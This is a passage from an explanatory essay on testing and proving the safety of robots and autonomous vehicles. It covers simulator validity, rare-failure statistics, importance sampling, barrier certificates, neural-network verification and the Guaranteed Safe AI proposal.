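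$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087,$$

so a controller that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the "true" rates here came from a conventional simulator. *ProWorld* (2026) attributes the problem partly to a lack of failures in the training data, and adds simulated ones. That makes sense, since a network that has mostly watched successful grasps will tend to generate more of them.

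*PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on a robot's undirected play, which includes a lot of fumbling. The model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with those measured on a real robot. Each real rate came from 20 trials, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by more than 20 percentage points either way. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that such agreement depends on which controllers the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misjudge one that reaches new situations or has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator.

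### Right score, wrong failure

A simulated test can give the correct success rate and still match the real test poorly. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduced how, where and when robot controllers fail. For the main results, they used a conventional simulator as the reference. They also compared this reference with itself to measure how much disagreement came from chance.

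The learned simulator that best tracked the controllers' success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference. When Zhang and colleagues compared the stages at which each controller failed, that simulator's correlation fell to 0.05. Repeat runs of the reference scored 0.94 and 0.90 on the same two measures, so chance doesn't explain the drop. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, 66% of reference runs failed while the robot was grasping the small block. In one learned simulator, only 6% failed at that stage and 46% failed later, while the robot was placing a block, so an engineer relying on it would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

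Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes to a scene that made a controller much less reliable. For example, turning a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees reduced one controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven learned simulators predicted that the controller would do better, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the learned simulators understated the size of the change in 95% of comparisons.

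This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose pairs for their large changes, and almost any inaccurate simulator will understate those. But these cases matter most to a safety tester, and a simulator that understates the changes makes the controller look more dependable than it is.

### "AI talking to AI"

Safety researchers have criticized the growing use of learned simulators for driverless cars. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that developers now have "AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is. Koopman also argues that even the best simulators can't anticipate every hazard. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, says that companies can only learn whether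 a world model is good enough by testing, and that they don't test enough. Cummings expects that using simulated data both to build and to validate these models will cause deaths.

The concern about circularity applies to actual systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company adapts one underlying model to drive, to simulate the world, and, as the "Critic", to look for bad driving. Suppose each version misses 1% of hazards. All three would miss the same hazard about once in a million cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in a hundred if they had all inherited the same blind spot. The real figure is probably in between, and no amount of simulated driving would reveal it.

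To validate OmniDreams, NVIDIA showed that it ranked four driving controllers in the same order as NuRec, a reconstruction-based neural simulator. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good stand-in for reality near the recorded route. That is reasonable, but the main advantage of OmniDreams is that it works far from the recorded route, where NuRec can't be used to check it.

Waymo and Waabi replied to the critics through Axios. Waymo said that in 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had been in a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers would have been. It also said that its internal benchmarks showed the highest level of realism so far. Waabi cited its 99.7% score, and Urtasun said that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

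Waymo's record on real streets is strong evidence that a process including a lot of simulation, along with much other work, has produced a car that crashes less than people do. It doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. The February model is too new to have contributed much to those miles, and a good record on ordinary roads is weak evidence about tornadoes. The internal benchmarks could be more relevant, but outsiders can't assess them because Waymo hasn't published the figures.

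The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Waymo itself says that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive on their own, and it uses that experience in training. Its cars also run a separate program that checks each path the driving model proposes. So the answer to Koopman's question is that the ground truth comes from real driving. The two sides still dispute whether the companies compare their simulators with real driving often enough in the situations where cars fail.

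### Matching failures as well as successes

Most paired tests end well on both sides, so a high rate of agreement is easy to achieve. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests both in simulation and on the road, with these results:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passes** | 985 | 5 |
| **Simulated car fails** | 5 | 5 |

The simulator matched the real results in 99% of tests, but it missed half of the real failures. A simulator that predicted a pass for every test would also have matched 99% of the results.

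A convincing study would start with real failures and report how many of them the simulator reproduces. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator reproduces at least 90% of a certain kind of failure, a tester needs 29 real examples, all of which the simulator reproduces, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. If the machine fails this way once in a thousand trips, collecting 29 failures would take about 29,000 trips. Testers will usually have to provoke failures instead, with awkward obstacles, bad light or faulty sensors, and then argue that these resemble the natural ones.

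Simulated failures also have to be repeated on the real machine. This exposes false alarms, but not failures that the simulation missed. Mixed reality helps because a real car can brake for a virtual child. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suggest using it to replay critical cases first found in simulation.

Each test needs several runs in simulation and several in reality. If a real robot fails a test half of the time, two real runs will agree only half of the time, and no simulator could be expected to do better. The tester should compare the failure rates in simulation and reality, and check how much the real rate varies when the real tests are repeated. The simulated and real failures should also happen at the same point and for the same reason. Some of the tests, and at least one of the controllers, should not have been used to tune the simulator.

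The delivery robot that ran a red light in Tallinn would make a good test case. Starship could rebuild the junction in its simulator, with the lighting and the sensor fault it reported, and see how often the simulated robot enters the crossing. It would also need to simulate similar junctions where the real robot waited correctly, since a simulator in which the robot ran every red light would reproduce the accident too.

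## Can simulation tell us how often a system will fail?

Good controllers fail so rarely that a tester may see no failures, even in a simulator that could reproduce every kind of failure perfectly. The tester then has to work out how much the absence of failures shows about the true failure rate.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction $p$ of its trips, and each trip is independent of the others. The chance that it completes $n$ trips without failing is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees $n$ passes can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

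$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a delivery robot makes 3,000 trips without hitting anyone, its collision rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this calculation the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations.

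*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

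Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes longer. It requires about 96 deaths ($1.96/\sqrt{96} = 0.2$), because the number of deaths varies by chance by roughly its square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

A simulator can cover such distances. At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, which 10,000 simulated cars running in real time would finish in about 46 days. The same cars would need about five years to drive 11 billion miles.

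The rule also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the trips the machine will make, so a million reruns of one scenario in a perfectly repeatable simulator count as one trial.

### Making danger common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the arithmetic. Let $p(x)$ be the real frequency of scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ its frequency in the tests, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Then

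$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, in which each failure counts as only $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure.

Suppose a child runs in front of the robot on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the child in one such case in 50. The collision rate is 1 in 500,000, so a tester would need about 50 million ordinary runs to see 100 collisions. If the tester makes a child run out in half of the runs instead, 10,000 runs will include 5,000 running children and about 100 collisions. The raw collision rate is then 1%. But the tests made running children 5,000 times too common, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of one. The corrected rate is

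$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000}}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}.$$

The method speeds up the search only for failures that the tester had in mind. The robot might also hit someone on one trip in 100,000 for a reason unrelated to children. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs have no running child, so there is a 95% chance that the test contains no collision of this second kind. The tester would then report a rate of 1 in 500,000 when the real rate is about six times as high, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) is part of ongoing research into estimates with guaranteed error bounds for a limited number of weighted runs.

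### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In the example above, a person chose which danger to make common. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to select the dangers instead. In their simulator, the cars around the one being tested normally behave like human drivers in recorded traffic. At certain moments, the network makes one of these cars more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

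The correction works as before, one time step at a time. If $m_t$ is what the other cars do at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the traffic situation, a crash counts as

$$W = \prod_t \frac{p(m_t \mid s_t)}{q(m_t \mid s_t)}$$

of a crash. If drivers naturally cut in once in 10,000 opportunities and the network makes them do it once in 10, a crash after one such manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash. After two, it counts as a millionth.

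Training the network was difficult because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, and the few informative moments get lost among the rest. The team therefore removed the uneventful steps, more than 99% of the total, before training. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, it made no progress when trained on all the steps but succeeded once the uneventful ones were removed.

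The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
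| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real car running open-source driving software reacted to virtual traffic.

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold. With natural traffic, every crash counts equally, and about 30 are enough for this precision. Crashes in the trained traffic are weighted, and a few with large weights can dominate the total, so the team needed more of them, about 290 by the published figures.

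Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates equal the result from the same simulator with natural traffic. Their work mainly covers road shape and the movements of other vehicles. They say that weather could be added later, but for now a car that always crashed on ice could still get a very low estimated crash rate.

### A ladder of near misses

Another way to reach rare failures is through a series of increasingly close near misses. Suppose a simulated robot comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian in one run in ten. In one-tenth of those runs it comes within 1 metre, in one-tenth of those within half a metre, and so on, with collision as the sixth step. The collision rate is the product of the six fractions, or one in a million.

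Each fraction is easy to measure because one-tenth is not rare. To get enough runs for the next step, the tester copies the scenarios that came closest to failure and makes small random changes to each copy, such as moving the pedestrian slightly. The tester keeps or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the scenarios' natural relative frequencies. With 1,000 independent runs at each step, the final estimate would typically be off by about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match the accuracy of these 6,000.

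Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, presented a refined version in 2020. Let $f(x)$ measure how safely scenario $x$ turned out, and call it a failure if $f(x)$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$. Instead of cutting off all scenarios above a certain distance, they make safe scenarios gradually less common, giving each a weight of

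$$p(x)\,e^{-\beta \max(0,\; f(x)-\gamma)}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, scenarios have their natural frequencies. The method raises $\beta$ in steps until mostly failures remain, and estimates the ratio by which the total weight shrinks at each step. To make this more efficient, it uses the slope of $f$ to find changes that would make a scenario more dangerous, and a neural network to transform the scenarios so that neighbouring steps overlap more, which makes the estimated ratios more accurate.

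The advantage over ordinary sampling grows roughly as $1/(p\,(\ln p)^2)$, where $p$ is now the failure rate. If the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the advantage grows about 36-fold.

In one experiment, a simulated rocket landing in gusty wind missed the landing pad 2.3 times in 100,000, according to 50 million ordinary runs. With at most 100,000 runs, the new method's estimates were typically off by about 10%, while ordinary sampling's were off by about 105%. In another experiment, average scores did not show which of two controllers for a racing game was safer. The scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, but one controller had disastrous races about 2.6 times as often as the other.

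Ladders work less well when near misses are poor guides to failures. In a task where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the failures occupied a thin, irregular region of starting states. A simple ladder with hard cut-offs did worse than ordinary sampling, although the refined version did better. Chaotic systems probably have this problem too. In a run much longer than the predictability horizon, a small early change to a near miss produces an essentially unrelated run, so the next step of the ladder gains little by starting from the near miss. The method should work better for short encounters.

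Engineers already use similar techniques on driving software, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about research methods. Their main difficulty was the number of variables needed to describe a scenario.

### Searches for failures

Engineers often want to find a failure so they can fix it, and don't need to know how common it is. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares two search methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle merges in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

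*Adaptive stress testing* trains a second program to choose the errors. That program loses points for using improbable errors and for runs that end without a collision, especially if the vehicles stayed far apart. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those, and repeats the process.

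| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The three results describe the same truck software. If the errors are realistic, the random runs put its collision rate in this scenario below 0.15%, by the rule of three. The searches show that the rate is above zero. The 94.6% figure measures how well the second program had learned to cause collisions, so a better search would raise that figure without making the truck more dangerous. The second program's collisions also relied on errors far less likely than those the diffusion method found.

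Even the 0.15% isn't a road collision rate, because Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow instead of measuring the truck's real ones. They found that in four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time. The other five were planning failures, which engineers can investigate. The search cost only about 50 cents of computing per collision.

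Some search tools count crashes that no driver could have avoided as failures of the tested car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 192 crashes found by one such tool. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of them, and they caused all 1,109 crashes found with another method.

### A billion simulated passes

All these methods estimate the failure rate inside the simulator. Suppose one real trip in a thousand includes a condition that the simulator lacks, such as an illuminated advertisement beside a traffic light, and the controller fails on one such trip in a hundred. These failures alone occur at a rate of

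$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

If the controller passes a billion simulated trips, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a billion on its simulated failure rate. The real rate is more than 3,000 times that bound. A second billion passes would halve the bound without changing the real rate. Importance sampling can't help, because it can only reweight scenarios the simulator can produce.

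Real tests can help if the tester knows about the condition. If it arises on one trip in 1,000, showing that it causes failures on fewer than one trip in a million means showing that the controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with it. That takes 3,000 real encounters without a failure. Collecting them in normal operation would take 3 million trips, but the tester might be able to stage them.

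Assuming the wrong frequencies causes similar errors. If children actually run in front of the robot on one trip in 1,000, but the tester assumes one in 10,000, the estimated collision rate will be ten times too low even if every simulated encounter is accurate. Sinha and colleagues assume that the tester knows the true frequencies, and warn that getting them wrong could lead to overconfidence.

### Certifying the simulator's failure rate

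*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who test on selected scenarios can't yet say when to stop or how much risk remains. Counting the faults they have fixed doesn't answer either question. An old study of large IBM programs found that more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

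Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios sampled as often as they occur in real driving. They would certify a simulator by showing, at a stated confidence level, that its estimate of this probability is within some tolerance of the estimate from road tests.

In the paper's invented example, a company records 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. After adjustment, its simulator gives 2.9%, which is close enough to certify with 95% confidence that the simulator's rate is within 2 percentage points of the real one. The company then simulates 50,000 scenarios and finds near misses in 2.83% of them. That figure has almost no sampling error, but the simulator may still be off by up to 2 points, so the company can say with 90% confidence only that the real rate is between about 0.7% and 5.0%.

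The 500 road tests alone give a range of about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so the simulated runs added nothing in this example. Zhao and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller tolerance, but that generally takes more road tests. For deaths, the tolerance would have to be well below one per 100 million miles. Showing that a simulator is that accurate would take about as much real driving as measuring the death rate directly. The approach is more promising for near misses and minor collisions, which happen often enough to measure.

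### Sifakis and coverage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, argues that simulated miles count as evidence only if a company links them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle settings. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview by 肖 (2026) published by the business outlet Yicai, Sifakis discussed an American company's claim to have driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which he considers technically meaningless. Sifakis advises CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing its own driverless taxis.

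Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody has a theory of *coverage* for driverless cars, meaning a way to show that the tests have covered every dangerous situation. Conventional software has such theories. If a program handles positive numbers one way and all other numbers another way, a tester can test both parts with two well-chosen inputs, because each represents many others.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues set out two conditions under which one driving test can stand in for others. They call a controller *rational* if passing a hard test means it will also pass easier ones. If it merges safely in front of a car 60 metres away, it should also do so when the car is 80 metres away. They call it *determinate* if starting the test partway through a manoeuvre doesn't change how the rest of it goes. A car that brakes correctly from 50 kilometres per hour should also stop correctly if the test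 begins at 30.

Of eight openly available driving systems tested on merging, changing lanes and crossing junctions, five passed some hard cases but had safety failures in easier ones. These were all four systems built around a single trained network and one of the four modular systems. The single-network systems failed this way in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenarios. One network merged in front of an approaching car but waited when a second car was following 10 metres behind the first, although the second car should have made no difference.

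These results undermine any claim that a few hard tests cover all the easier ones, but estimating a failure rate doesn't require coverage. The rule of three works even for a controller that is neither rational nor determinate, provided the trials are a fair sample of real trips. Sifakis's demand to cover every dangerous situation fits a claim about limits. For rates, the relevant demand is to link simulated miles to real ones, and an accident-free total of 10 billion miles doesn't meet it. Coverage as Li and colleagues define it would also leave gaps, because their paper deals with normal conditions and excludes burst tyres, temporary roadworks and drivers who break the rules.

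### When scenario testing works best

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for choosing scenarios carefully. Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to pull out into a junction, and traffic on the main road may travel at up to 15 metres per second. The hardest case the car can handle safely is a vehicle approaching at that speed from 60 metres away. If the vehicle is closer, the car should wait. Li and colleagues concentrated their tests around such boundaries. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight systems misjudged the change from waiting to going in 48% to 72% of cases. These percentages don't measure crash rates on the road, but random driving might have taken a very long time to expose the weakness.

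Zhao and colleagues give formulas for when testing selected scenarios finds a fault sooner than random driving. The table applies these formulas to two invented faults, each confined to one of 100 types of scenario. The tester can run 10,000 tests, either choosing scenarios at random or running 100 tests of each type.

| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
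| Chance of failure in that situation | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that random tests miss the fault | 90% | 37% |
| Chance that selected scenarios miss it | 0.003% | 95% |

Selected scenarios are far better at finding the first kind of fault but much worse at finding the second, because too few of them test for it. A developer who doesn't know which kind remains has reason to use both methods.

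Scenario tests can also help estimate a failure rate if the developer knows how common each type of scenario is. If a robot passes 3,000 tests with a running child, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. If those encounters occur on one trip in 10,000, they cause a collision on fewer than one trip in 10 million. Testing this one kind of danger on random trips would take about 30 million trips to produce 3,000 encounters. The scenario tests can replace those trips only if the frequency comes from real streets and the simulated children run as real ones do.

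## What can be proved about a machine in the physical world?

Passing tests can't establish that a robot will never leave its safe limits, so that claim needs a proof. Such proofs exist even for some chaotic systems. But they are about the equations used to describe a machine, and researchers disagree over how much they can establish about the machine itself.

### Following every path at once

The most direct proof method is to calculate the *reachable set*, meaning every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. If none of these states is dangerous, one calculation has shown that the system is safe, whereas testing would require infinitely many runs.

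In a chaotic system, the set soon becomes too large to be useful. Suppose someone measures the starting value for the rule $4x(1-x)$ as between 0.300 and 0.301. The table shows the range of values $x$ could then have.

| Step | Possible values of $x$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 to 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.069 to 0.088 |
| 8 | 0.448 to 0.719 |
| 9 | 0.808 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.620 |
| 11 | 0 to 1 |

After eleven steps, the calculation no longer rules out any value between 0 and 1. A starting range a thousand times narrower would postpone this by only about ten steps.

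These ranges are exact, which is possible only because the rule is so simple. For most systems, software calculates an *overapproximation*, a larger set that certainly contains every state the system can reach. If this set contains no dangerous state, the system can't reach one. But the set may also include dangerous states that the system could never reach.

Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest methods, treats $x$ and $1-x$ as if they could vary independently. For the starting range above, it multiplies the smallest $x$ by the smallest $1-x$, and the largest by the largest. The resulting range for step 1 is 0.8388 to 0.8428, which is 2.5 times as wide as the true one. By step 3 the upper end is 1.027, a value that $x$ can never have. Better methods track how quantities depend on each other, which delays this overestimate. But no method can guarantee a range narrower than the true one,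 which chaos stretches.

### A boundary the system cannot cross

A proof can also ignore individual paths and look for an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves once inside it. For the same rule, one line is enough:

$$4x(1-x) = 1-(2x-1)^2.$$

If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $2x-1$ is between −1 and 1, its square is between 0 and 1, and so is the next value of $x$. The argument covers every starting value in the range and any number of steps, and it requires no measurements.

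An invariant set proves safety if it contains every permitted starting state and no dangerous state. This set can't prove that $x$ stays below 0.9, and no other proof could, because nearly every path eventually exceeds 0.9.

For a machine with several state variables, engineers often describe the boundary with a *barrier certificate*. This is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

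- $B$ is zero or less at every permitted start.
- $B$ is above zero at every dangerous state.
- $B$ never increases while it is at or above zero.

To reach a dangerous state, the system would have to pass through $B=0$ and keep rising, which the last condition rules out.

Take the delivery robot, and the limit that it must never be moving while a person is within half a metre. Let $v$ be its speed, $d$ the distance to the person, $a$ the hardest braking its tyres allow, and $w$ the fastest that people approach. A suitable function is

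$$B = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a} + 0.5 - d.$$

The $v^2/2a$ term is the robot's stopping distance, and $wv/a$ is how far the person can walk while it stops. In any dangerous state, $v$ is above zero and $d$ is below 0.5, so $B$ is positive. Now suppose the controller brakes as hard as it can whenever $B$ is zero or more. Its speed then falls at the rate $a$, while the distance shrinks at no more than $v+w$, so

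$$\frac{dB}{dt} \le -(v+w) + (v+w) = 0.$$

If the robot and the person both move at 1.5 metres per second on dry paving, the robot has to start braking when they are 1.07 metres apart. Once the robot has stopped, the rule keeps it still until $B$ is negative again, even if the person walks right up to it.

The limit holds for every path slower than $w$, even if the person dodges, hesitates or reacts chaotically to the robot, so the proof doesn't need to predict where the person will be. But it also depends on the model's other assumptions. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the robot and the person come 30 centimetres closer than the proof allows. On wet leaves, the two would together cover 1.72 metres before the robot stopped, so a robot that began braking at 1.07 metres would hit a person who kept walking.

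A function like this is easy to find for one robot and one pedestrian, but often too hard to find by hand for a complicated machine. Researchers can instead train a neural network to serve as $B$ and have a separate program check that it meets the conditions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a research programme of the same name at the British public funding agency ARIA, calls these *neural certificates*. Checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one, so AI can do the search while people rely only on a small checking program.

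### Questions no program can always answer

A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with abrupt switches, as in a robot that switches between driving and braking. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995) that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every hybrid system, whether its equations allow it to reach a dangerous state. The problem is therefore called *undecidable*, and it remains so even for some systems that contain only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch that can pause.

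Even systems this simple can imitate a computer. Asking whether the system ever reaches a certain state is then the same as asking whether a certain program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that for all programs.

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), Cristopher Moore extended the result to some kinds of smooth motion. In his systems, the digits of a position act as a computer's memory. Their behavior can be impossible to predict even when the starting state is known exactly, whereas chaos alone prevents prediction only when that state is known approximately. But these systems need unlimited digits, and noise in a real machine would wipe out all but the first few. Moore's result is therefore a bigger obstacle to building general-purpose verification software than to verifying any particular robot.

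Undecidability applies to whole classes of systems, and many systems in an undecidable class have easy proofs. The braking robot is a hybrid system, and its proof took a few lines. Henzinger and colleagues also identified a class for which an algorithm always gives an answer. In these systems, each variable changes at a rate between set limits, and resets whenever those limits change.

Engineers can therefore choose designs that are easy to verify. Steve Omohundro, who argues for provably safe AI, has replied to critics that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design the important ones so that a proof is possible. Such designs often perform worse. For example, a robot that brakes hard whenever $B$ reaches zero will stop for many people who were about to step aside.

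Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve. Robin Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that simplified forms of the problem of an AI system checking its own behaviour are NP-complete, so every known method becomes impractically slow on the hardest large cases. Young proposes safety bounds that physical parts enforce whatever the software does. For example, gearing could keep a delivery robot's wheels below 1.5 metres per second, which would limit how hard the robot could hit someone even if its controller failed completely.

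### Proofs about neural networks

The braking proof assumed a simple written rule. If the controller is a neural network, someone has to prove that the network obeys the rule for every input it might receive.

Suppose a tiny network takes a distance $d$ between 1 and 2 metres and calculates a braking strength

$$u = \max(0,\,d-1) + \max(0,\,2-d).$$

Each of the two terms is a *neuron*. Adding them shows that $u$ is always 1 in this range. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic bounds each neuron on its own, between 0 and 1. This only bounds $u$ between 0 and 2, so the verifier can't prove even that $u$ is at least 0.5. But if it splits the distances at 1.5 metres and treats each half separately, one neuron is at least 0.5 throughout each half, and the proof succeeds.

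Splitting works well with one input but takes far more computation with many. Halving the range of each of 10 inputs produces 1,024 cases, and halving 100 produces about $10^{30}$. A small camera image has thousands of inputs. Modern verifiers split only where necessary and use tighter bounds than intervals, but large networks are still hard to verify.

Two annual competitions give an idea of the problem sizes involved. In ARCH-COMP, the tools have to prove properties of a network in closed loop with a machine's equations of motion. The controllers in its 2023 round had roughly 50 to 500 neurons, and most tasks covered 1 to 20 seconds of motion. One was a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, which had to keep a safe distance from the car in front for five seconds. VNN-COMP uses much larger networks, including, from 2022, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.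 But its tools only have to check what a network outputs for a small range of inputs, with no machine in the loop. In the easiest tasks for that classifier, only a few pixels could vary.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing researcher, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for useful verification, and that a proof becomes irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. The point about rounding is a sound warning against careless proofs, but a verifier can include a bound on rounding error, as it can for sensor error.

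Even with faster verifiers, engineers can't check a vision network against a complete specification, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that engineers can often still specify safety for the whole vehicle. For example, they can require that it never move while a person is within half a metre, without mentioning pixels. But proving that the vehicle obeys this rule requires an assumption about how far the vision network can misjudge the distance, and whether it can miss the person altogether.

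### The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems in general, not only for robots. The paper's 17 authors include Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence in systems that could do great harm, and propose that each such system should come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee has three parts:

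- A *formal world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a proven upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The guarantee can therefore concern either a limit or a rate. The proposal ranks the options for each part. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is on the second-lowest of six levels for the model. Randomised tests are at level 3 on the verifier's scale of 0 to 10, and strong guarantees require level 8 or above.

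Human behaviour is particularly hard to model in a way that is both accurate and understandable. The suggested solution is *nondeterminism*, where the model lists things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of them. The braking proof did this by covering every path the person could take at a speed below $w$.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that chaos makes a good enough model impossible, and give three replies.

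They begin with uncertainty, which the model can include. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ steps. A controller that is safe in the model is then safe in the world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The formula is reasonable, but it shows how much a proof can depend on the model's reliability. If a robot takes ten steps a second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee is 96% for an hour and only 42% for a day. For 99% over a year of continuous operation, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, confirming that by observation alone would take about 300 years without a single model error, so the proof would still depend on an impractically long test. Physical knowledge can sometimes shorten the test, for example by ruling out pedestrians who walk at 100 metres per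 second. It helps less in estimating how often a camera misses someone.

They next reply that an AI system able to threaten humanity would presumably have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if the world could be modeled accurately. This may be right about deliberate plans, but it doesn't apply to accidents. A robot can start a crush in a crowded station even if neither people nor the robot can predict how the crowd will move.

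Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches need fewer assumptions. Counting collisions on real streets, for example, requires future trips to resemble past ones, but it doesn't require anyone to know the friction of wet leaves.

### How cautious can a model be?

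*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several critics of the proposal, in particular Andrew Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson mainly objects that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that the program would run without certain internal faults, but no one had proved that the spacecraft would land.

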